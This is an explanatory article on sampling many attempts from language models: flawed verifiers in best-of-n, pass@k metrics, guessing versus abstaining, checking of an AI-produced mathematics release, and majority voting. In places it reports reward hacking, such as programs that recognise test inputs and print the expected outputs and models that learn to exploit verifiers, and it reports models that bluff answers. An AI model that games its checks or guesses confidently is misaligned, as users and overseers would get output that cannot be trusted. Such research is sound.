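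Extra attempts can make the result worse if the verifier's scores for them are less accurate. Suppose a second style of answer has the same distribution of quality, but the verifier's errors in scoring it have a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because the verifier reacts unpredictably to unusual formatting. If a user makes eight attempts in each style, the chosen attempt comes from the second style 89% of the time. The average quality of the chosen attempt is 0.58, compared with 1.01 if the user had made only the eight ordinary attempts.

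### The risks that a flawed verifier rewards

When only the best attempt counts and the verifier is accurate, it helps for attempts to vary in quality, for example by trying an unusual algorithm that may be much faster. If the verifier makes mistakes, it also helps for attempts to vary in how much the verifier overrates them, so trying something that may fool it can work equally well. In an extreme case, a program recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem.

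Training for several attempts can make this worse. Suppose a model solves a prompt 0.1% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts. About 98% of accepted attempts are then wrong. Because the verifier accepts only 5.1% of all attempts, the prompt appears hard, and pass@8 training gives it about 5.5 times its usual weight. The extra weight mostly reinforces mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with such verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses.

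A flawed verifier can also reverse the earlier advice to raise the temperature when making more attempts. When a learned verifier chose among Gemma 2B's answers, Chow and colleagues found that lower temperatures generally worked better. At high temperatures, accuracy fell faster as the number of attempts rose, probably because the verifier wrongly rated some of the more random outputs as good.

### When more attempts make the result worse

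Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Another 1% of its answers contain a trick that fools the verifier, and the rest are plainly wrong. The verifier scores correct answers 1, plainly wrong ones 0, and tricks slightly more than 1. If the highest-scoring of n answers is chosen, it is correct when the n answers include a correct one and no tricks, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.79^n.

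| Attempts | Chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

At first, extra attempts mainly help find a correct answer, but after 14 attempts they mainly turn up wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Researchers call this rise and fall in accuracy *over-optimization*, or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the standard early reference, studied how optimizing against an imperfect scoring model can lower true performance.

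Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the fall can happen even when the verifier is accurate on average. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error of the scores over the model's ordinary outputs. In the trick example, the mean squared error is only about 0.01 because the verifier makes a large error on just 1% of answers, but best-of-n selects for those answers. In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to √(n × mean squared error) until the result can get no worse.

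They also tested up to 8,192 attempts per question. On school mathematics problems, choosing answers with the smallest of four scoring models lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% compared with a single attempt. Choosing with the largest raised accuracy by 13.1% with the same number of attempts, so thousands of attempts aren't always harmful.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difference to the distribution of the verifier's errors in *Whether or Where?*. They assume that true quality has a maximum and that errors are independent of quality. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are rare enough that an extremely high score is still good evidence of quality, and more attempts keep helping. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error, so the chosen attempt eventually becomes no better than a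 random one. Without the independence assumption, it can become worse than random if the errors vary most for low-quality attempts.

Gui and colleagues looked for this drop in 65 combinations of task and scoring model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found it rarely and only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics with up to 256 attempts, they found no significant drop when the scoring model received both the question and the answer. Over-optimization therefore seems less common with ordinary numbers of attempts than the theory might suggest. These tests can't rule it out with more attempts, though, because a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 would rarely appear among 256.

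### Stopping earlier or trusting high scores less

The simplest remedy is to make fewer attempts. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method, HedgeTune, for finding the best number. Gui and colleagues limit the number of attempts only for tasks where the highest-scoring answers are worse than average. Both methods need a sample of answers whose true quality is known.

Quality can rise again after it first falls, so stopping at the first fall is not always right. Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality has at most one peak or trough as n rises, but the analysis by Gui and colleagues shows that this depends on how quality varies with score. If one answer in 10,000 in the trick example were correct and scored higher than the tricks, accuracy would rise, fall, and eventually rise again.

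Another approach is to limit how strongly a high score affects the choice. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, chooses an answer with probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. In the trick example, correct answers and tricks have almost the same score, so with a suitable threshold the method returns about 20 correct answers for every trick, as in the original attempts. It is then correct about 95% of the time, and extra attempts don't lower its accuracy. In the test with the smallest scoring model, the method raised accuracy by 0.9%, whereas best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%. In many other tests, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

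*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones. In its experiments, results kept improving with more attempts, while those of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. The method probably also penalizes correct but unusual answers.

### Dropping rare answers first

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025; published at the ICLR conference in 2026) combines scoring with a count of how often each answer appears. The method groups attempts by final answer, drops answers that make up less than a chosen share of all attempts, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. It can also return the top k answers for a user who can try several.

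This works because a verifier with a low average error can't be badly wrong about a common answer. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the verifier could overrate an answer the model gives 1% of the time by a full point. It could overrate an answer the model gives 25% of the time by at most √(0.01/0.25) = 0.2 points.

The guarantee assumes that there is one correct answer, which the model gives with probability p. With a threshold of 0.75p and enough attempts, the expected loss is at most the error in the correct answer's own score plus an amount proportional to

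√(mean squared error / (p × k))

This limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so making more of them can't push the loss above it. Di and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In the trick example, the threshold would be 15%. With several hundred attempts, the method would discard the tricks and nearly always return the correct answer.

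Setting the threshold this way requires knowing roughly how often the model is right. If the threshold is too high, the method throws away rare correct answers, and finding those is often the reason for making many attempts. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, since two correct programs or proofs are rarely identical.

Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on 500 mathematics problems, using 500 attempts at each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When each method returned one answer, best-of-n got 83.6% right and Best-of-Majority got 86.0% to 87.4%, depending on the threshold. Plain majority voting got 86.4%, so most of the improvement over best-of-n came from considering how often each answer appeared. On harder competition problems, best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of attempts rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly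 steady.

### Training around the flaws or improving the verifier

A developer can also let the verifier choose an attempt during training but reward the model only if that attempt is actually correct, as in the method of Chow and colleagues described earlier. This improved best-of-32 results and raised single-attempt accuracy from 22% to 26%. Training on the verifier's own scores worked poorly, probably because the model learned to exploit them. However, the developer needs the true answers during training.

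Improving the verifier addresses the problem more directly. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better best-of-n selection from using a finer scoring scale, judging each attempt several times and scoring each criterion separately. But repeated judging helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar tested a panel of eight AI judges on mathematics answers and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one therefore made almost no difference. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, majority voting raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

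How strict the verifier should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied an AI judge that checked repairs to real software. With one attempt per problem, rejecting repairs that the judge rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no other attempt to use. Iyengar's planning method, which learns from a small sample of attempts with known results, used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

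## Guessing instead of abstaining when failed attempts cost nothing

A model that isn't sure of an answer can guess, or it can *abstain* by saying it doesn't know. If only the best of several attempts counts and the verifier makes no mistakes, abstaining is never better than guessing.

As explained earlier, a correct attempt helps only if all the others fail. A guess that is right with probability p therefore raises the chance of at least one success by

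p × (chance that all the other attempts fail)

The amount an attempt adds is never negative, and an attempt that abstains adds nothing. Even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is therefore worth making if failure is not penalized.

When only the best of several attempts counts, guessing can produce very high scores on tests with few possible answers. A model that picks one of four options at random is right 25% of the time. Over eight such attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 0.90.

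| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, picks at random each time | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Knows nothing, repeats its first pick | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Knows half the answers, abstains on the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Knows half the answers, picks at random on the rest | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The model that answers half the questions correctly and abstains on the rest does better with one attempt than both models that lack the answers, but with eight attempts it does much worse than the one that varies its guesses.

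The ignorant model scores 0.90 only because the verifier can already identify the correct answers. A user with such a verifier could check all four options directly. Luck matters much less in tasks such as writing a proof, where a random guess almost never works.

### Correcting pass@k for lucky answers

Lucky answers complicate the debate over Yue and colleagues' finding that original models overtook their trained versions at large k. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue that when k is large, a high pass@k can reflect luck rather than reasoning. One of their sets of probability problems has only 30 distinct correct answers. The original model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 answers would be expected to solve 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

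Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves each problem in half its attempts, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first model has a higher pass@8 (0.996 against 0.5), but its Cover@0.8 is 0, while the second model's is 0.5.

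Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. The weight is k(1 − τ)^(k − 1), the same expression that sets a prompt's weight in pass@k training. For k = 8, 90% of the weight falls on τ below 0.25, so random guessing among four options scores 0.90 on pass@8.

They then compared the original model with trained versions on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. These are the average percentages for the original and two of the trained versions:

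| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| Trained with GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| Trained with KL-Cov, which encourages exploration | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

On the probability problems in this test, the original model led the trained versions at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply once τ reached just 0.025. It could solve some problems occasionally but almost none reliably. Luck is unlikely to explain everything Yue and colleagues found, though, given their programming results.

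*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar correction, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly several times. With five options, a random guesser has about a one-in-ten-million chance of being right all ten times in ten attempts and a 0.6% chance of being right at least six times. Another measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

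Users of Cover@τ have to set τ above the success rate of a random guess. Cover@0.2, for example, would give full marks to someone guessing among four options. But a high τ excludes rare successes, which are what a user with a proof checker wants. Cover@τ also does not reward abstaining, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both count as failures.

### Right-or-wrong grading of a single attempt

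Guessing also raises a model's expected score when it gets only one attempt. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading is one reason models continue to state falsehoods confidently. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

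"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Right-or-wrong grading is the same as a threshold of zero. A penalty of a third of a point is enough to make a random guess among four options worth nothing on average.

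Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. If the penalty is unknown, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the instructions state it, one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting when it abstains. They also want to add these penalties to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate test of false statements.

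The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but it does not measure how many of a model's false statements are due to grading. The paper traces many errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to imitate text.

The penalty loses much of its effect if a test keeps only the highest score from several attempts. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a guess is right 10% of the time. With one attempt, a guess loses 8 points on average, so the model should abstain. With eight attempts, the highest score is negative only if all eight answers are wrong, and a single abstention prevents that. A model that guesses in 55% of its attempts and abstains in the rest gets an average highest score of 0.33 points, while one that always abstains gets zero. To discourage these guesses, the test has to deduct points for every wrong attempt.

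### How a verifier changes the threshold

When a verifier checks the answers, a wrong one does harm mainly if the verifier accepts it. Let f be the chance that this happens, V the value of a right answer and L the loss from accepting a wrong one. If the verifier accepts every right answer and abstaining is worth zero, a guess gains pV on average and loses (1 − p)fL. The model should therefore guess when

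p / (1 − p) > fL / V

With no verifier, f is 1, and this becomes the rule of Kalai and colleagues with L/V equal to their penalty. If accepting a wrong answer costs five times as much as a right one is worth, the thresholds are:

| Share of wrong answers accepted (f) | Guess if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% (no verifier) | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.05 |
| 0% | 0 |

A model that is 50% sure of its answer should abstain when a user will act on that answer directly, but guess when a test suite will catch nine out of ten mistakes.

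If every attempt has the same p and f, and the user keeps the first answer that the verifier accepts, the number of attempts doesn't change the threshold. But extra attempts increase the average loss from a bad guess. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, one attempt loses 0.2V on average and eight lose 0.66V. With eight attempts, the verifier will almost certainly accept something, and 29% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

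A developer should measure f on guesses, since a verifier may accept a plausible guess more often than an ordinary mistake. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept a bluff.

Checking has a cost too. If each check costs c, a guess is worth making only when pV is greater than (1 − p)fL + c. Suppose a correct proof is worth 100 hours of a mathematician's time and checking one takes five hours. Even if the mathematician never makes a mistake, a proof with less than a 5% chance of being right is not worth checking. But if the person who runs the model doesn't pay for the checking, they have no reason to hold back such a proof. (An attempt can also do harm while it runs, which adds a further cost.)

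### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematics problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The fully solved problems are about 6% of those attempted.

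Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI was therefore selecting among problems rather than among many attempts at one problem, but the trade-off is similar, because a failure on one of the other 3,600 or so problems used up little more than computation. OpenAI published the number of problems attempted, so readers can work out the success rate.

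OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

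A wrong proof can do more harm than wasting a reader's time, because other papers may rely on it. One mistake led to two other papers being withdrawn. Such dependence is common in the release. For example, its solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results.

A computer can do much of the checking. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. None of the three withdrawn papers included Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper.

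The post includes a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the false version as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

The more common problem in OpenAI's release is Lean code that covers only part of a paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the code is correct for what it covers. But a reader who notices only that a paper comes with Lean code may think the computer has checked more than it has.

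Some statements take much more work to check than others. One of OpenAI's results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so an expert can check it quickly. To check the statement in the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Running the code can also take a lot of computing power. Someone who tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic.

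OpenAI paid for the attempts, produced the Lean code and has promised to fund workshops on understanding the results. Other mathematicians are left with most of the remaining work, which includes comparing the Lean statements with the papers and reading the proofs that have no code. Five weeks after the release, Xena noted that nobody had yet made these comparisons systematically, but saw no reason to expect them to fail. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warn that rushing would at best waste resources.

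If a company had to pay for these checks before releasing a proof, it would have a reason to hold back the proofs least likely to be right. It could also leave everyone else less to check by publishing each proof with a short statement that an expert had compared with the paper.

### Paying a model to abstain

Developers can also change the incentive during training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave two small models a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". A guess earns p − (1 − p) on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2. The models trained on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". These are the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions afterwards:

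| Reward for abstaining (r) | Answer if p is above | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The results broadly fit the rule. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained. That was the best policy, because a model's best guess among four options is always at least 25% likely to be right. When the reward was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. It had been right only 47% of the time before training, so abstaining on everything was its best policy if it couldn't tell which of its answers were right. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

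Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen3 got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 therefore reduced wrong answers by about 22 percentage points and right answers by about 20. Whether this is an improvement depends on the verifier. Suppose again that a right answer gains V and an accepted wrong answer loses 5V. With no verifier, training reduces the average loss per question from 0.95V to about 0.04V. But if a verifier rejects 90% of wrong answers, the original model does better, with an average gain of 0.51V compared with 0.43V after training.

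Abstaining was harder to teach on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training with a reward of −0.25 it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, training it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

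### Whether the habit carries over to single answers

A model may learn to guess in training, where a verifier discards its failures, and then keep guessing when it answers a user who has no verifier. In theory, training for several attempts should make this worse. If wrong answers and abstentions both get zero reward, training for pass@1 already favours guessing. Training for pass@8 multiplies that incentive by 8(1 − p)^7, where p is the chance that the guess is right. This factor is about 1.1 when p is 25% and 6.9 when p is 2%, so the added incentive is mainly towards guesses that are unlikely to be right.

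Training for pass@8 also teaches a model to vary its guesses, so a user who asks once may not even get the most likely answer. It is uncertain how far either habit would spread to other kinds of question, but training on one prompt can change answers to another, as the interference described earlier shows.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how readily finished models guess. They gave ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, then compared each model's preference for starting an answer with its preference for starting a phrase such as "I don't know". On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. In about 98% of cases, this preference matched what the model then wrote.

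The models often had information that should have made them more cautious. Between an answerable and an unanswerable question, their preference for answering was stronger for the answerable one about 81% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a subset of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers strengthened the preference for answering, and later ones weakened it, but often too little to change the decision. A small program that used these components' activity to decide when to abstain was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference.

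These experiments show that models guess when they have reason not to, but they don't show why the models learned to guess. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare versions of a model trained for different numbers of attempts, so the link to pass@k training remains an inference. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model on the same problems, one for pass@1 and one for pass@8, and letting both abstain. They would then ask each copy unanswerable questions, with one attempt per question, and compare how often it guessed.

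If the habit does carry over, a developer could try telling the model in the prompt whether a verifier will check its answer and how serious a mistake would be. The model could then tell the two situations apart and learn to guess in one and abstain in the other. An instruction without matching training probably isn't enough. When Jha and colleagues told the untrained models to answer only if certain, Qwen3 abstained on 7.3% of the medical questions and still got 27.3% wrong.

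## Majority voting and the attempts it favours

Best-of-n needs a verifier, and many questions don't have one. For example, someone who asks a model to work out the tax on an unusual transaction has no test suite to check the answer. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, so it doesn't need a verifier, but it does need answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

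The method is usually called self-consistency, a name that comes from a 2022 paper by Xuezhi Wang and others. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, puts the gains in that paper at 5 to 17 percentage points. Later results vary much more, and an eighteenth-century theorem about juries helps explain why.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group of people voting between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. If each voter independently has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches 1.

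Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right decision when at least six of them are right, which has probability

C(11, 6) × 0.6^6 × 0.4^5 + … + C(11, 11) × 0.6^11 = 0.75

With 101 such voters, the majority is right 98% of the time. But the theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

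### More than two possible answers

Most questions that people put to a model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that the right answer then doesn't need half the votes. If each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single answer, it is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters are added. They calculated how often it wins outright:

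| Chance of the right answer | Chances of the wrong answers | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 75.3% | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2 | 66.4% | 93.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.35 | 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% |

The voters in the last row are right less often than those in the row above, yet the right answer wins more often because its nearest rival is much weaker. If the right answer has probability a and its only serious rival has probability b, the number of votes needed for a 95% chance of winning is roughly

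2.7 × (a + b − (a − b)²) / (a − b)²

For 0.4 against 0.3, this is about 190 votes. For 0.4 against 0.35, it is about 810, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra attempts make majority voting more likely to return it. Wang and colleagues, who varied GPT-4o-mini's prompts, state that with unlimited attempts, voting succeeds only if the right answer is the most likely one, whereas best-of-n with a perfect verifier succeeds if the right answer has any chance of appearing. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Eleven attempts will include the right answer 98% of the time, but a vote over many attempts will almost always return the wrong one.

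### Two approaches under a vote

In the earlier crash example, approach A is right in 60% of cases and approach B in the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds of case. Suppose the task now ends in a number instead of a repair, so a user can take a majority vote on the answers.

If the wrong approach always gives the same wrong number, the vote chooses between A's number and B's. Its chance of being right is 0.4 + 0.2V, where V is the chance that A wins, so it can never exceed 0.6 however many attempts the user makes. Mixing the approaches lowers the chance below 0.6. If each attempt uses A with probability 0.6, a vote over eleven attempts chooses A's number 75% of the time and is right 55% of the time, while a single attempt using A would be right 60% of the time.

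Now suppose the wrong approach gives a different wrong number every time, perhaps because it forces the model to guess a missing quantity. The right number then wins whenever at least two attempts reach it. If each attempt picks an approach by tossing a coin, a vote among eleven attempts is right more than 99% of the time. If every attempt uses A, the vote is right only 60% of the time, because in the other 40% of cases no attempt reaches the right number.

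Variety therefore helps a vote only if the wrong attempts disagree with one another. The best attempts for voting are steady ones, each more likely to be right than to make any particular mistake, with errors that are independent. Best-of-n needs only one success, and with a good verifier it doesn't matter whether the failures agree. (A user with a fallible verifier can combine votes and scores, as Best-of-Majority does.)

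Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this account. On a set of mathematics problems, adding ideas from four different models to the prompt raised the share answered correctly at least once in 100 attempts from 73% to 79%. When the researchers took a majority vote instead, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement.

### What correlated errors do

Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a witness who lies convincingly and misleads the whole jury. Attempts by one model share a prompt and all of the model's parameters, so they have even more in common than jurors do.

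The effect depends on the form the correlation takes. The table compares three models that are each right on 60% of single attempts, using questions with two possible answers:

| Model | 1 attempt | 11 attempts | 101 attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| The same, but on 37.5% of questions all attempts repeat the first | 60% | 70% | 84% | 85% |
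| Right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the rest | 60% | 54% | 50% | 50% |

The second model's vote is right with probability c × p + (1 − c) × V, where c is the share of questions on which its attempts repeat one another, p = 0.6 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and V is the chance that the first model's vote is right. Repetition reduces the benefit of voting, but the vote is never less accurate than a single attempt.

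The third model does get worse, even though the correlation between any two attempts is 0.375 in both cases. A user therefore can't tell from the average correlation whether voting will help. The third model is also the most realistic of the three. Its attempts at any one question are independent, but on some questions a wrong answer is the most likely one, and a vote almost always goes wrong. Its limit of 50% is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most likely.

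Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem than Condorcet's, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. It requires that voters have a 70% chance of being right at least as often as they have a 30% chance, and likewise for every other pair of chances equally far above and below one half. A model that is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions and 30% of the time on the rest meets this condition. Its single attempts are also right 60% of the time on average, but a majority vote among eleven attempts is right 71% of the time, and this figure approaches 75% as more attempts are added. The third model in the table fails the condition because its chance of being right is often 30% but never 70%.

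### Votes among different models

Using several models may not solve the problem, even when they make different mistakes. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models on 356 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. In every group, at least one of the other two models was right on some questions that the best model got wrong, but the majority vote beat the best model in only 10% of groups. When Kim chose the best model using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote did better in 19% of groups.

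Part of the reason is that two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. If three models are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right only 87% of the time. Shared mistakes make this worse. Kim found that, among groups of similar ability, those whose members failed on the same questions gained less from voting. Kim also cites earlier findings that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

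Beating the best model is a demanding test, and a user who doesn't know which model is best may still prefer a vote to picking a model at random.

### Hard questions on which voting backfires

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) examines results on individual questions instead of averages. Two small models made about 64 attempts at each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

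| Model | Single attempt | Vote among 64 | Questions on which voting hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting made the models less accurate on most questions but slightly more accurate overall, because a typical loss is smaller than a typical gain. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points when the right answer comes up 10% of the time and a wrong one leads, but it can raise accuracy by 55 points when the right answer comes up 45% of the time and leads. Voting is therefore the better choice for a user who wants the highest total score, despite the alarming percentages in the last column. Those percentages matter more to someone who asks a single hard question and takes a large majority as proof.

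Agreement among attempts was poor evidence that an answer was right on these questions. When at least three quarters of Qwen's attempts agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its attempts agreed least. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight attempts and accepting the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise taking the full vote. This reduced the number of attempts by about a third but did not improve accuracy.

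Giving confident attempts more votes would not have helped separate right answers from wrong ones either. In a further test on Qwen, even attempts that disagreed with the most common answer chose their option with typical odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best. The model's reasoning had already determined the answer by the time the model wrote it.

Both models are small and do no extended reasoning, and Llama scores barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. But stronger models can be consistently wrong too. Bahuguna describes tests by Zhang and others (2026) in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% stayed at least 80% consistent when the researchers reworded the question.

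### Which models gain from voting

Karouzos and colleagues measured how voting among 16 attempts affected the Olmo 3 models at different stages of training. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model. Voting works worst on questions designed to produce one particular mistake, because the wrong attempts all agree.

On school mathematics problems, voting raised the original model's accuracy by 24% and the fully trained Think model's by only 0.4%. The Think model was already right on 93% of single attempts, so it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison used two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct solutions were about twice as varied gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%.

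Majority voting counts only final answers, so being able to reach the correct answer by several methods doesn't help directly. It probably helps indirectly because the model makes different mistakes with each method, so its wrong answers are less likely to agree. Adding varied prompts doesn't reliably have the same effect, perhaps because a new prompt can also lead the model to make the same new mistake in many attempts.

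### Agreement as a filter

An agent can commit itself to a mistake long before it gives an answer. Mehta ran four models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 200 questions that required searching through several documents. The table compares a vote among three runs with a stricter rule, under which the agent answers only if all three runs agree:

| Model | One run | Vote among three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
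|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong actions, such as a bad search, that lead different runs to the same wrong answer. Llama gained the most, and only a quarter of its errors came from questions on which its runs behaved consistently, compared with 61% for Claude.

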